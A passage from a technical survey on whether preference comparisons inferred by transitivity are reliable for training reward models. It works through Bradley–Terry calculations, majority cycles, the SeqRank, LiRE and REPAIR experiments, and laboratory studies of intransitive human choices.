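The software usually has one label per pair and doesn't know the underlying probabilities. It also can't tell whether a label went against the more common answer. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.75 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.9 for A over C, as Bradley–Terry requires, and all labels are independent. The first two labels can form a chain in either direction:

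- A over B and B over C, with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625
- C over B and B over A, with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

In the remaining cases B wins both comparisons or loses both, and the software infers nothing. Among the chains, 0.5625 / 0.625 = 90% lead to A over C, the same rate at which a direct label would favor A. The two rates match for any rewards, because the ratio of the two chain probabilities equals the Bradley–Terry odds of A over C. So if the Bradley–Terry model is right, a comparison inferred from two independent labels is as reliable as a label from a person, although it is not independent of the labels it came from.

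The result depends on errors becoming rare when the gap in quality is large. Suppose instead that the annotator has a fixed ranking but gets 10% of labels wrong, however obvious the answer. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, an inferred comparison is right 84% of the time, against 90% for a direct label. The loss comes from triples in which B is really the best or the worst of the three. A chain through B then requires exactly one error, and the inferred comparison is right only half the time. With a 5% error rate, an inferred comparison is right 91% of the time, against 95% for a direct label.

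The rate of cycles from noise alone can be worked out in the same way. With three labels on three items there are eight possible patterns, of which two are cycles, so an annotator who tosses coins produces a cycle 25% of the time. With probabilities of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9, the chances are

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 5.625%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 5.625%

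In total, 11.25% of labeled triples are cyclic. The rate is 18% when the probabilities for the two neighboring pairs are both 2/3, and 2% when both are 0.9. An annotator who has a fixed ranking but makes errors at a constant rate e produces cycles in e(1 − e) of triples, which is 9% when e is 10%.

A modest share of cycles means a larger share of contradicted inferences. Each cyclic triple contains three two-step chains, and in every one of them the third label contradicts the inference. A transitive triple contains only one chain, and the third label confirms it. If a share q of all triples is cyclic, the share of inferences that a direct label would contradict is

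3q / (1 + 2q)

For q = 11.25%, fresh labels would contradict 28% of the inferred comparisons, even with no cyclic preferences in the data. In many of these cases, the error would be in the fresh label.

The chance that a data set contains at least one cycle is a poor measure of noise, because it rises quickly with the number of items. If every pair is labeled by a separate coin toss, the chance of a cycle is 25% with three items, 62.5% with four and 88% with five.

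### Labels from different people or sessions

In the standard example of Condorcet's paradox, a third of the voters hold each of the adviser's three rankings. Suppose that annotators are split the same way among ABC, BCA and CAB, and that nobody makes mistakes. The software infers A over C from the labels A over B and B over C.

If both labels come from the same person at the same moment, the inference is certain to be right about that person, because only the ranking ABC agrees with both. If they come from two people drawn at random, a label from a third person will favor A over C only one time in three. In a quarter of cases, the inferred preference for A over C matches neither of the first two people's preferences, because one ranks the options CAB and the other BCA. The same calculation applies to one person whose ranking changes between sessions, as the adviser's does.

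Inference across people also distorts the data as a whole. With independent labels, 80% of the chains through B lead to A over C, as Bradley–Terry predicts when each premise has probability 2/3, but only 33% of people prefer A to C. This is an instance of the general result that comparisons inferred from independent labels always occur in the proportions Bradley–Terry predicts, whatever people actually prefer. Adding these comparisons to the data is harmless if the model is right, but hides the evidence against it if it is wrong.

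Cycles are frequent here too: if a different random person labels each pair, a third of all triples will be cyclic, which is more than labeling by coin toss would produce. One third is also the highest rate that independent labels from any mixture of rankings can reach, so a higher rate would need another explanation.

Inferring only from labels that one annotator gave in one session avoids most of these errors. This restriction matters much more when people disagree than when they largely agree. *Human or Synthetic?* reports agreement rates of 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. If every pair were equally contested, those rates would correspond to majorities of 89% and 72%. An inference that combines labels from different people would then be right at least 77% of the time for helpfulness and at least 45% of the time for summaries.

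Inferences that are correct for each annotator can still misrepresent the group. If every annotator in the Condorcet example labels A against B and B against C, only the labels from those with the ranking ABC form a chain, because the others rank B first or last. All the inferred comparisons will then favor A over C, although two thirds of the annotators prefer C. Complete rankings, such as those for InstructGPT, don't have this problem, since every annotator contributes every pair. SeqRank has it when its labels come from annotators with different rankings.

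### Majority labels and large sets of answers

In the Condorcet example, majority votes on the three pairs form a cycle too. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how likely such cycles are when annotators rank n answers to the same prompt. They assume that every annotator has a strict ranking and, in their first result, that all possible rankings are equally likely and annotators choose independently. With at least three annotators,

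P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle, and with it the chance that a scalar reward model can match every majority preference, therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

The probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of answers grows, because separate groups of three answers are independent chances for a cycle. Three annotators produce a cycle on three answers only if their rankings are the three rotations of one order. Once the first annotator's ranking is fixed, the other two must hold the two remaining rotations, which happens with probability 2/36 = 1/18. Nine answers contain three separate groups, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least about 16%. With 100 answers there are 33 groups, and the probability is at least about 85%. The true probabilities are higher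 because other groups of three, which overlap these, can also contain cycles.

However, the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1/18 for any number of answers, so a direct majority vote would still contradict 15% of two-step inferences. Adding answers makes it nearly certain that a reward model gets some majority preference wrong, but it doesn't make a typical inference less likely to be right.

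Liu and colleagues call equally likely rankings a strong and often unrealistic assumption. Their second result relaxes it with the Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight, where better answers have higher weights. The same exponential bound holds if all weights lie between two fixed positive limits. The range of quality therefore stays the same as answers are added, and more and more of them are nearly tied.

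This second result is weaker evidence against reward models than it seems. In the Luce model, the probability that one answer ranks above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The population's preferences therefore contain no cycle if the weights differ, and a scalar reward model can represent them exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel of annotators is a noisy sample of the population. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) proves that if the underlying preferences contain no cycle, even counting ties, the chance of a majority cycle falls exponentially as the number of voters grows. For a fixed set of answers, more annotators would remove these cycles, but not a cycle like Condorcet's, which exists in the population itself.

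In a separate calculation, Liu and colleagues drew random population shares for the six possible rankings of three answers and found that about 6% of the draws produced a majority cycle. This figure again assumes randomness, with every way of dividing people among the rankings equally likely, and is not based on measured preferences.

Real voters and annotators agree more than random rankings would. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread. It also cites simulations with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, a common model in political science. One option beat every other by majority in 98% of cases with three options but only 59% with 50. When the number of voters is odd and there is no such winner, there is always a majority cycle, so at least 41% of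 the 50-option elections contained one.

The closest test on AI outputs is *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which panels of five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs per prompt. If the designers had ranked at random, 21.1% of panels would have produced a majority cycle. The observed rates ranged from 6% to 15% across nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, and the difference from chance was statistically significant for four of them. Samples of the same size from other data sets had cycle rates of 11% for sushi, 15% for films and 6% for photo-style AI images. The designers also agreed far more than chance would predict on every criterion, so their rankings were clearly not random.

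The low cycle rates don't rule out factions with different tastes. Two camps with opposite rankings would produce no majority cycles, because the larger camp would win every vote. Zhu and colleagues conclude otherwise because they expect factions to raise the rate. The rates also don't measure cycles within a single designer's preferences, since the researchers converted each designer's six comparisons into a ranking before counting.

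## Training experiments with inferred comparisons

Most of the evidence that inferred comparisons improve training comes from simulated robots, with labels that a program computes from a known reward. These experiments can test whether additional correct pairs improve the robot's performance, but not how often inferred pairs would match a person's preferences, because ranking clips by a single number always produces transitive labels.

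### SeqRank with a simulated annotator

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank in 2023 on 11 tasks. In five, a simulated body has to walk, run or hop, and in the other six, a simulated arm has to do something such as open a door or hammer a nail. The simulated annotator always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers trained ten robots for each task and method, each with a different random seed. Within a task, every method got the same number of labels, which ranged from 200 to 40,000 across tasks.

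The table gives average reward for the first five tasks and average success in percent for the rest. The last column shows root comparison's lead over independent pairs divided by the standard error of that lead, calculated from the published standard deviations. If this value is above about 2, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Task | Independent pairs | Sequential | Root | Root's lead in standard errors |
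|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 1.3 |
| Cheetah run | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 1.1 |
| Quadruped walk | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 3.6 |
| Humanoid walk | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 1.5 |
| Hopper hop | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 2.9 |
| Button press | 95.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 0.7 |
| Door open | 77.9 | 77.4 | 97.8 | 1.5 |
| Drawer open | 65.3 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 1.5 |
| Sweep into | 68.4 | 55.7 | 88.0 | 1.3 |
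| Window open | 55.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 0.8 |
| Hammer | 31.0 | 30.8 | 48.8 | 1.2 |

Root comparison did better on all 11 tasks, which would happen about once in 2,000 times if the two methods were equally good. But its lead on most individual tasks was within the noise. With independent pairs, the success rate for opening the door had a standard deviation of 41.3 points, so some robots evidently learned the task and others failed almost completely.

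The paper's main gains for root comparison, 29.0% in locomotion and 25.0% in manipulation, are relative increases in average performance. In manipulation, the average success rate rose from 65.7% to 82.1%. In locomotion, the four-legged robot accounts for 63% of the total gain, and without it the relative gain falls from 29.0% to 13%.

Sequential comparison gained 10.3% in locomotion but only 1.2% in manipulation. It scored lower than independent pairs on three tasks, by half a point or less on two and by 12.7 points on "sweep into". Hwang and colleagues suggest that the weak result in manipulation may come from poorer generalization, which their theory predicts for sequential comparison. The drop on "sweep into" is less than one standard error, so it may also be due to chance.

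It is unclear how much of root comparison's success comes from the inferred pairs, because the method also changes the questions. It asks each time whether a new clip beats the best one so far, which concentrates the labels on the difference between good and very good behavior, a difference that matters late in training. Sequential comparison infers nearly half as many pairs, so it should have achieved nearly half of root comparison's gain if only the number of inferred pairs mattered. It achieved about a third of the gain in locomotion and a twentieth in manipulation. These figures suggest the choice of questions matters a lot, though the noise is too large for a firm conclusion. The paper's main text reports no run that keeps the same questions and leaves out only the inferred pairs.

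A robot's score is also an indirect measure of its reward model. With enough labels, the four-legged robots trained with root comparison did better than robots trained on the true reward. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward being denser, so it gives the robot useful feedback more often.

### LiRE and the shape of the reward

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE in a setting where the robot learns only from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. They built new data sets because on the usual ones robots can do well even with wrong or constant rewards. With 500 labels from a simulated annotator, LiRE reached an average success rate of 74.8% over eight arm tasks. SeqRank reached 50.3%, independent pairs 40.4%, and four other published methods between 15% and 43%. Training on the true reward gave 86.1%. LiRE averaged 66.1% with 200 labels, more than the 43.8%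 that independent pairs reached with 1,000.

Much of this lead comes from how LiRE converts rewards into odds, which is unrelated to transitivity. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A over B are e^(r_A) / e^(r_B). LiRE keeps all rewards positive and sets the odds to r_A / r_B. Odds of 3 to 1 then correspond to a gap of 4 between rewards of 2 and 6, but a gap of 12 between rewards of 6 and 18. This widens the reward differences among the best clips, so training on these rewards more strongly favors the best behavior over the second best.

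Choi and colleagues tried both formulas with each way of collecting labels. The table gives average success in percent over the four tasks for which they report every combination, again with 500 labels:

| Labels | Bradley–Terry formula | LiRE's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 30.2 | 48.9 |
| SeqRank | 51.5 | 58.9 |
| LiRE's ranked lists | 39.8 | 73.4 |

SeqRank and LiRE, which both infer comparisons, beat independent pairs in both columns. This is better evidence for them than the headline results. But which of the two does better depends on the formula. Under Bradley–Terry, LiRE did worse than SeqRank, even though it trained on about 11 pairs per label and SeqRank on about two.

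Pairs labeled as equal evidently add much less than pairs with a winner. Raising the simulated annotator's threshold for a tie gives the software more pairs per label, but robots did better with a lower threshold. With the highest threshold, LiRE did no better than independent pairs on the button task.

Longer lists did help. The researchers divided 500 labels into lists of different sizes, from single independent pairs to one list that used all 500:

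| Labels per list | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, success in % | 36.9 | 59.5 | 53.6 | 65.1 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 77.7 |
| Lever pull, success in % | 70.2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |

Theory had given little reason to expect this. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that earlier performance guarantees for learning from rankings do not improve as rankings get longer, and can get worse.

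The gains from ranked lists do not seem to come only from faster training, because they grew when training ran much longer. With the Bradley–Terry formula, ranked lists led independent pairs by 45.9% to 40.4% over all eight tasks after 300 passes over the data, and by 74.6% to 56.7% after 5,000. This lasting advantage could still come from the shared clips alone, because none of these runs leaves out only the inferred pairs. LiRE's formula, by contrast, mostly sped up training. For ranked lists, its advantage over Bradley–Terry shrank from 29 points to 6 with longer training.

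Choi and colleagues also trained reward models on the full ranking, without splitting it into pairs. The model took ten clips at a time as input and learned to match scores based on their ranks. With 500 labels, average success was 67.0%, against 74.8% for pairs, but nearly all of the difference came from one task. The two approaches were about equal on the other seven, so splitting a ranked list into pairs is convenient but probably not essential.

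### Labels from people

Hwang and colleagues also had 35 people train a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Five trained it from scratch with 200 labels, and the other 30 gave 20 labels to improve models already trained on simulated labels. In the runs from scratch, root comparison earned 47.7% more reward than independent pairs, and sequential comparison earned 38.6% more.

The participants also preferred the new methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average satisfaction was 2.20 with independent pairs, 3.00 with sequential comparison and 3.93 with root comparison, and the differences were statistically significant. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favorite so far. This benefit comes from the questions participants were asked, so it would remain even if the software inferred no labels by transitivity.

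The task was unlikely to produce cyclic preferences. In Hwang and colleagues' survey, the most important criterion was the distance the cheetah covered. Someone who judges by distance alone ranks all clips by one number, as the simulated annotator does, except for mistakes when two distances look alike. A task with competing goals, such as speed and steadiness, would have been a harder test.

LiRE's test with human labels is smaller still. One of the paper's authors gave 200 labels with each method for a single task, pressing a button from above. Choi and colleagues report these success rates:

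| Formula | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 38.0% | 40.9% | 78.3% |
| LiRE's | 43.3% | 74.1% | 90.7% |

The result is encouraging because LiRE came first under both formulas. But it depends on one annotator, who knew the methods and judged a task with an obvious goal.

Hwang and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to place a block at a target. It trained for 20,000 steps in simulation and then 3,000 steps in the real world, with 800 labels. The arm succeeded in 34.4% of attempts with independent pairs, 41.0% with sequential comparison and 50.5% with root comparison. Here, the reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 75.8% to 80.9% and 84.9%. The paper gives no spread for these averages.

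These studies also found that the methods tolerate real annotators' mistakes on simple tasks, and that people find the methods less tiring. Neither paper reports how often annotators would have agreed with the inferred comparisons, though this would have taken little effort to measure. If each of the five people who trained the cheetah from scratch had labeled 20 of the inferred pairs, the researchers would have had 100 direct checks.

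### Training on wrong labels

The simulated annotator in LiRE's main experiments makes no mistakes, so Choi and colleagues tested the effect of errors separately by flipping up to 30% of the labels at random. Success fell less steeply with ranked lists than with independent pairs when both used the same formula. On the lever task, lists with 30% of labels flipped did better than independent pairs with no errors.

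This is surprising, because a wrong answer during binary search puts a clip in the wrong place in the list, and the software then infers several false comparisons from that place. If a clip needs three comparisons and each is wrong 30% of the time, all three are correct, and the clip reaches its exact place, only 34% of the time. But later correct answers limit the damage by moving the clip back toward its true place. Suppose the list holds clips 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the annotator wrongly ranks clip 7 below clip 4. Clip 7 is then compared with 2 and 3, beats both, and ends up just below 4, so it is ranked incorrectly against 4, 5 and 6 but correctly against 1, 2, 3 and 8.

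Random flips are a mild test of transitivity. They affect different clips each time, so their effects partly cancel out over many labels. A person with a settled cyclic preference would give the same answers on similar clips, so the errors would add up.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, try to correct wrong labels before adding new comparisons. Their method, REPAIR, gives each item a win–loss rate:

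win–loss rate = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) / comparisons

It then ranks the items by this rate and replaces the original labels with pairs generated from the ranking. Suppose four summaries have the true order A, B, C, D and annotators have labeled all six pairs, but one flipped label puts D above A. The labels now contain cycles, such as A over B, B over D and D over A. The win–loss rates are 1/3 for A and B, and −1/3 for C and D. The ranking therefore has two levels and yields four pairs, A and B each over C and D. All four are correct, including A over D, which reverses the flipped label. However, the new set omits A over B and C over D, which the annotators had labeled correctly.

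REPAIR thus produces transitive labels without inferring them by transitivity, and its labels can differ from those that transitivity would give. Given the labels A over B, B over C and C over D, transitivity orders all six pairs. The win–loss rates are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so B and C tie, and REPAIR loses the label a person gave that pair. Given A over B, B over C and D over C, transitivity doesn't order B and D, but the win–loss rates put D above B. Liu, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the rate ignores indirect comparisons. They chose it because it is simple, works with few labels and doesn't depend on the order in which labels arrive.

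To test REPAIR, the researchers took 14,800 human comparisons of text summaries. These comparisons contained few cycles, and the researchers flipped 10% of them at random. REPAIR turned the result into 30,900 pairs without any cycles. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model to judge summaries and tested it on 200 cases, measuring how often it agreed with human labels and how often its judgments of five randomly chosen summaries contained no cycle. In an appendix, they repeated the test with REPAIR's data cut to the size of the original set.

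| Test | Training data | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | No training | 64.3% | 81.1% |
| Main | Labels with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% |
| Main | REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% |
| Equal size | No training | 62.9% | 84.7% |
| Equal size | Labels with 10% flipped | 71.3% | 92.4% |
| Equal size | REPAIR | 69.1% | 96.3% |

REPAIR made the model's judgments more consistent but no closer to human ones. With equal amounts of data, agreement with human judgments fell by 2.2 points. Liu, Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to information lost by sampling pairs at random, but with only 200 test cases it could also be chance. The gain in consistency is not large compared with the noise, since the untrained model's score differs by 3.6 points between the two tests, about as much as REPAIR added in the main one. But consistency was higher with REPAIR in every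 test, including one on search results, where the share of sets without a cycle rose from 86.7% to 91.3%.

Replacing the win–loss rate with a method that does use indirect comparisons made little difference. Ranking the summaries with a Bradley–Terry model gave 71.2% agreement and 98.6% of sets without a cycle, while Elo ratings gave 71.4% and 97.7%. Training on the flipped labels alone gave 71.3% agreement.

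Consistency has some practical value of its own, because a program that sorts items by asking a model to compare two at a time goes wrong if the model's answers form cycles. On the search results, REPAIR raised the correlation between such a program's ranking and the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61. But the reference ranking came from GPT-3.5, so this is evidence about imitating another model rather than predicting human preferences.

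### Getting more from each label without transitivity

If the aim is to need fewer labels, transitivity is only one way to stretch them. Wang, Sun and Li (2026), in *Preference is More than Comparisons*, use similarity instead. They work on dueling bandits, a family of problems in which a program repeatedly chooses two of K items and asks a user which is better. The aim is to find the item that beats every other more than half the time, while showing the user as few poor items as possible. Each question has a cost, called regret:

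regret of one question = (Δ_i + Δ_j) / 2, where Δ_k = P(best item over k) − 1/2

If the best item beats i 70% of the time and j 90% of the time, the regret from comparing i with j is the average of the two margins above 50%, or (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. Once the program has found the best item, it can pair that item with itself, which adds no regret.

For each pair of items, the program estimates the probability that the user prefers one to the other, with a confidence interval whose width shrinks as 1/√n after n labels. Standard methods use only the labels for that pair, while Wang and colleagues also use labels from similar pairs. If a user prefers a to b, and c resembles a while d resembles b, the label counts as weaker evidence that the user prefers c to d. A weight w between 0 and 1 represents how closely the two pairs are related. The program first groups items by their features, then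 asks the user or a language model how strongly the preferences depend on each other.

A borrowed label can also do harm. It adds an observation but lowers the average weight, and the method widens the interval to compensate. If a pair has n labels of its own, borrowing one more narrows the interval only if

w > √(n² + n) − n

The threshold is 0.41 for n = 1 and 0.49 for n = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as n grows. A borrowed label therefore helps only if it is worth roughly half a real one or more. SeqRank and LiRE have no comparable rule and give inferred comparisons the same weight as labels from a person.

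The paper's bound on total regret shows the same trade-off. It grows with K̂² / w_min, where K̂ is the larger of the number of groups and the size of the largest group, and w_min is the smallest weight in use. For 100 items in ten groups of ten, K̂² is 100, compared with K² = 10,000 without groups. A smallest weight of 0.1 would raise K̂² / w_min to 1,000.

Wang and colleagues tested their borrowing method with simulated users based on the preferences of 5,000 people for ten types of sushi and 60 people for ten cars. Across 2,000 questions, it had lower regret than standard methods, which did better than three methods based on the Bradley–Terry model. This is evidence against imposing that model on a group's preferences, but not specifically against transitivity, because the three methods also assume that reward is a weighted sum of an item's features. On a synthetic problem with 100 items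 and only 200 questions, the Bradley–Terry methods did better than the standard ones. With so few labels, even a wrong assumption can work better than treating every pair separately. The borrowing method also improved on its standard counterparts when choosing between chatbot answers. All these experiments measure how quickly a program finds good items, so they don't show whether borrowed labels would train a better reward model.

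*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) trains reward models on both real and artificial answers. It represents each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model, and synthesizes new preferred and rejected embeddings. A small network trained on the real and synthetic pairs beat fully trained reward models that used artificial text, while using much less computation. The method doesn't need a chain of labels, so it also works when every prompt has only two answers.

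Another option is to record the strength of each preference, which LiRE tries to recover from ranked lists. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this for chatbot answers with four annotations per pair, treating agreement between annotators as a sign of a strong preference. Response time, which would have been free to collect, was not a useful signal. With agreement as the signal, the reward model scored 3.0 points higher than a plain Bradley–Terry model on the benchmark RewardBench, and matched the plain model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. But because each pair needs four labels, a project that would otherwise collect one label per pair would need 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as many labels, although the four opinions would also make the data more reliable.

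## Laboratory experiments that looked for cyclic choices

None of the training experiments was likely to include anyone with cyclic preferences. Psychologists and economists have looked for such people since the 1950s, at first with little success. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven preference experiments from 1953 to 1962, none of which found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky's explanation was that experimenters who pick options without a theory are unlikely to find a set that produces a cycle. He and many later researchers therefore started with an intransitive decision rule, calculated a set of options on which it produces a cycle, and tested whether people's choices over those options were also cyclic.

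These rules compare two options attribute by attribute instead of judging each as a whole. In Tversky's general form, a person prefers A to B if

φ₁(a₁ − b₁) + φ₂(a₂ − b₂) + … > 0

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of A and B on the first attribute (speed, say), and φ₁ turns the gap between them into points for or against A. If every φ is a straight line through zero, the sum is A's total minus B's total. Each option then has a single score, as in a scalar reward model, and preferences are transitive. With two attributes, preferences are also transitive if both φs are curves of the same shape. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, even one curved φ produces a cycle on some set of options. So anyone who compares options this way on three or more attributes, and gives large gaps more or less than their proportional weight, has cyclic preferences, though perhaps only among options that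 are hard to find.

### Counting the attributes in favor

One crude way to choose between two options is to pick the one that is better on more attributes, regardless of how much better it is on each. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, studied the choice of a marriage partner. Suppose three candidates rank A, B, C on intelligence, C, A, B on looks and B, C, A on wealth. Someone using this rule would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters.

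May concluded that utility theory, which requires transitivity, cannot reflect people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations. The strength of the evidence is unclear, because later accounts of May's study differ. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, say May reported that some people are systematically intransitive, but Tversky counts the study among the seven that found no significant violation of transitivity. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners. All four transitive models they tested explained the choices better than four models that allow cycles.

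Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, tried the counting rule on 98 economics students, who made hypothetical choices between states of health. One set of options was:

| Option | Risk of immediate death | Further years of life | Days with migraine per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15 | 1 |
| B | 33% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 13% | 30 | 2 |

B offers more years and fewer migraines than A, C offers more years and a lower risk than B, and A offers a lower risk and fewer migraines than C. Someone who chooses whichever option is better on more attributes will therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Only one student made this cycle, while five made the opposite one. In another set built on the same principle, two students made the predicted cycle and six made the opposite one. About 6% of students cycled in the first set and 8% in the second, compared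 with the 25% expected from random choices.

### Ignoring small differences

Cycles were much more common in experiments based on a lexicographic semiorder. Under this rule, a person chooses by the most important attribute if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise by the next one. The annotator who judged robots by steadiness whenever their speeds looked alike was using a rule of this kind.

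The gambles that Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues (2010) used in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* show how this leads to a cycle:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 29% | $145.00 |
| B | $475 | 32% | $152.00 |
| C | $450 | 35% | $157.50 |
| D | $425 | 38% | $161.50 |
| E | $400 | 41% | $164.00 |

Suppose a person looks at the odds first but ignores gaps of three percentage points or less. The odds of A and B then count as equal, so the person takes the larger prize, A. For the same reason, the person takes B over C, C over D, and D over E. But the odds of A and E differ by 12 points, so the person takes E over A.

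The number of cycles depends on how large a gap the person ignores. Five gambles form ten triples, and the rule makes the following number of them cyclic:

| Largest gap in odds that the person ignores | Pairs decided by the prize | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points | 4 | 3 |
| 6 points | 7 | 5 |
| 9 points | 9 | 3 |
| 12 points | 10 | 0 |

Five is the highest number possible with five options. A person who ignores either all of the gaps or none of them chooses transitively, so an experimenter has to space the gambles to suit the participants.

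Kalenscher and colleagues analyzed data from 27 people, who faced each of the ten pairs 20 times in a brain scanner. One participant chose A over B every time and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 5% of the time. The same reversal occurred further along the chain, which is consistent with ignoring gaps of three points. Participants could see the differences between gambles, since in control trials, where the two gambles differed only in prize or only in odds, every participant consistently chose the better one. The researchers classified 17 of the 27 as intransitive, but a commentary on the study by Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) found good support for models that allow cycles in only seven of 30 participants.

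A person like this would cause many errors in a system that infers comparisons. If SeqRank's sequential method showed the gambles in order from A to E, the person would choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. The software would infer the other six pairs, and for someone who ignores three-point gaps, all six would be wrong. With root comparison, the same person would choose A over B, C over A, C over D and E over C. The software would infer four more pairs, and two of them, C over B and E over D, would be wrong.

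Inferred comparisons usually join distant items, which are easy pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. Under a semiorder, however, a wide gap makes the person switch to a different attribute, so distant pairs are the most likely to be reversed.

Tversky's experiment, which Kalenscher and colleagues adapted, used gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chances of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The cards showed the prize as a number but the odds only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the odds easy to disregard. Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers suggested a semiorder. These eight judged each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One of them chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of trials with neighboring gambles, but in only 15% of trials with the two extremes. Six of the eight violated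 weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test.

One participant later described the rule almost perfectly, saying he chose by payoff when two gambles were close and by odds when they were far apart. Yet when Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their choices had satisfied it. Tversky pointed out that everyday decisions rarely reveal a cycle, because someone who has picked B over A and then C over B seldom goes back to compare C with A. SeqRank can miss cycles for the same reason, since it infers that last preference instead of collecting it.

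Tversky also tested the rule on choices between college applicants instead of gambles. He described the applicants to 36 students by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Fifteen students showed signs of a semiorder. He estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each of them ignored, and used the estimate to design new applicants. When these students chose between the new applicants in a second session, 31% of their triples were cyclic. The semiorder predicted 30%, while noisy choices that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity would have given 20%.

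### Regret and probable winners

Regret theory assumes that people compare what each option would pay under the same event, and that they especially dislike missing out on a much larger payoff. The events take the place of attributes, and large gaps get more than their proportional weight. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested the theory in 1991. Schmidt and Stolpe give one of their sets of options:

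| Option | Event 1 (40%) | Event 2 (30%) | Event 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7.50 | 7.50 | 1 |
| Q | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Squaring the gaps is a simple way to give large ones extra weight. For P against Q, this gives

−0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 4.5² − 0.3 × 2² ≈ 2.4

The result is positive, so P is preferred to Q, mainly because Q pays much less under event 2. The same calculation gives 7.6 in favor of Q over Z and 0.4 in favor of Z over P, which completes a cycle. Without squaring, the order would be Q, P, Z, with average payoffs of 5.80, 5.55 and 5.00. In the experiment, 28 people made the cycle that regret theory predicts and one made the opposite cycle. This imbalance is not decisive evidence of cyclic preferences because, as Schmidt and Stolpe explain, errors by people with transitive preferences can also favor one direction.

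Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a rule that picks whichever option is more likely to pay more, regardless of how much more. Each of their lotteries had three equally likely payoffs in pounds. In one set, X paid 15, 15 or 3, Y always paid 10, and Z paid 27, 5 or 5. X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, and Y pays more than Z just as often. But Z pays more than X five ninths of the time, because it does so whenever it pays 27, and also when it pays 5 and X pays 3.

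One hundred students at the University of Warwick judged ten such sets and a control set modeled on older experiments. They answered every pair twice, with other tasks in between, and played one of their choices for real money. Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the answers to the three pairs formed a cycle, but the rate varied enormously with the payoffs:

| Set | X | Y | Z | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
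| Highest rate | 15, 15, 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 27, 5, 5 | 59% |
| Nearly the same payoffs | 15, 15, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 30, 3, 3 | 21% |
| Control | 12, 12, 0 | 7, 7, 7 | 28, 0, 0 | 6% |

The students repeated 68% of their choices, so they weren't choosing at random, even though the average is close to what coin tosses would give. The 59% is also well above one third, the most that any mixture of transitive rankings can produce when a ranking is drawn independently for each choice. In that set, 26 of the 100 students made the same cycle both times. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (Butler, 2020), a reply to a later reanalysis, reports that the reanalysis generally supports these findings.

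However, the rule that inspired the lotteries did not explain the cycles. Most ran in the opposite direction to the one it predicted, with participants choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. The experiment is therefore better evidence that some sets of options produce cycles than that people choose the option more likely to win.

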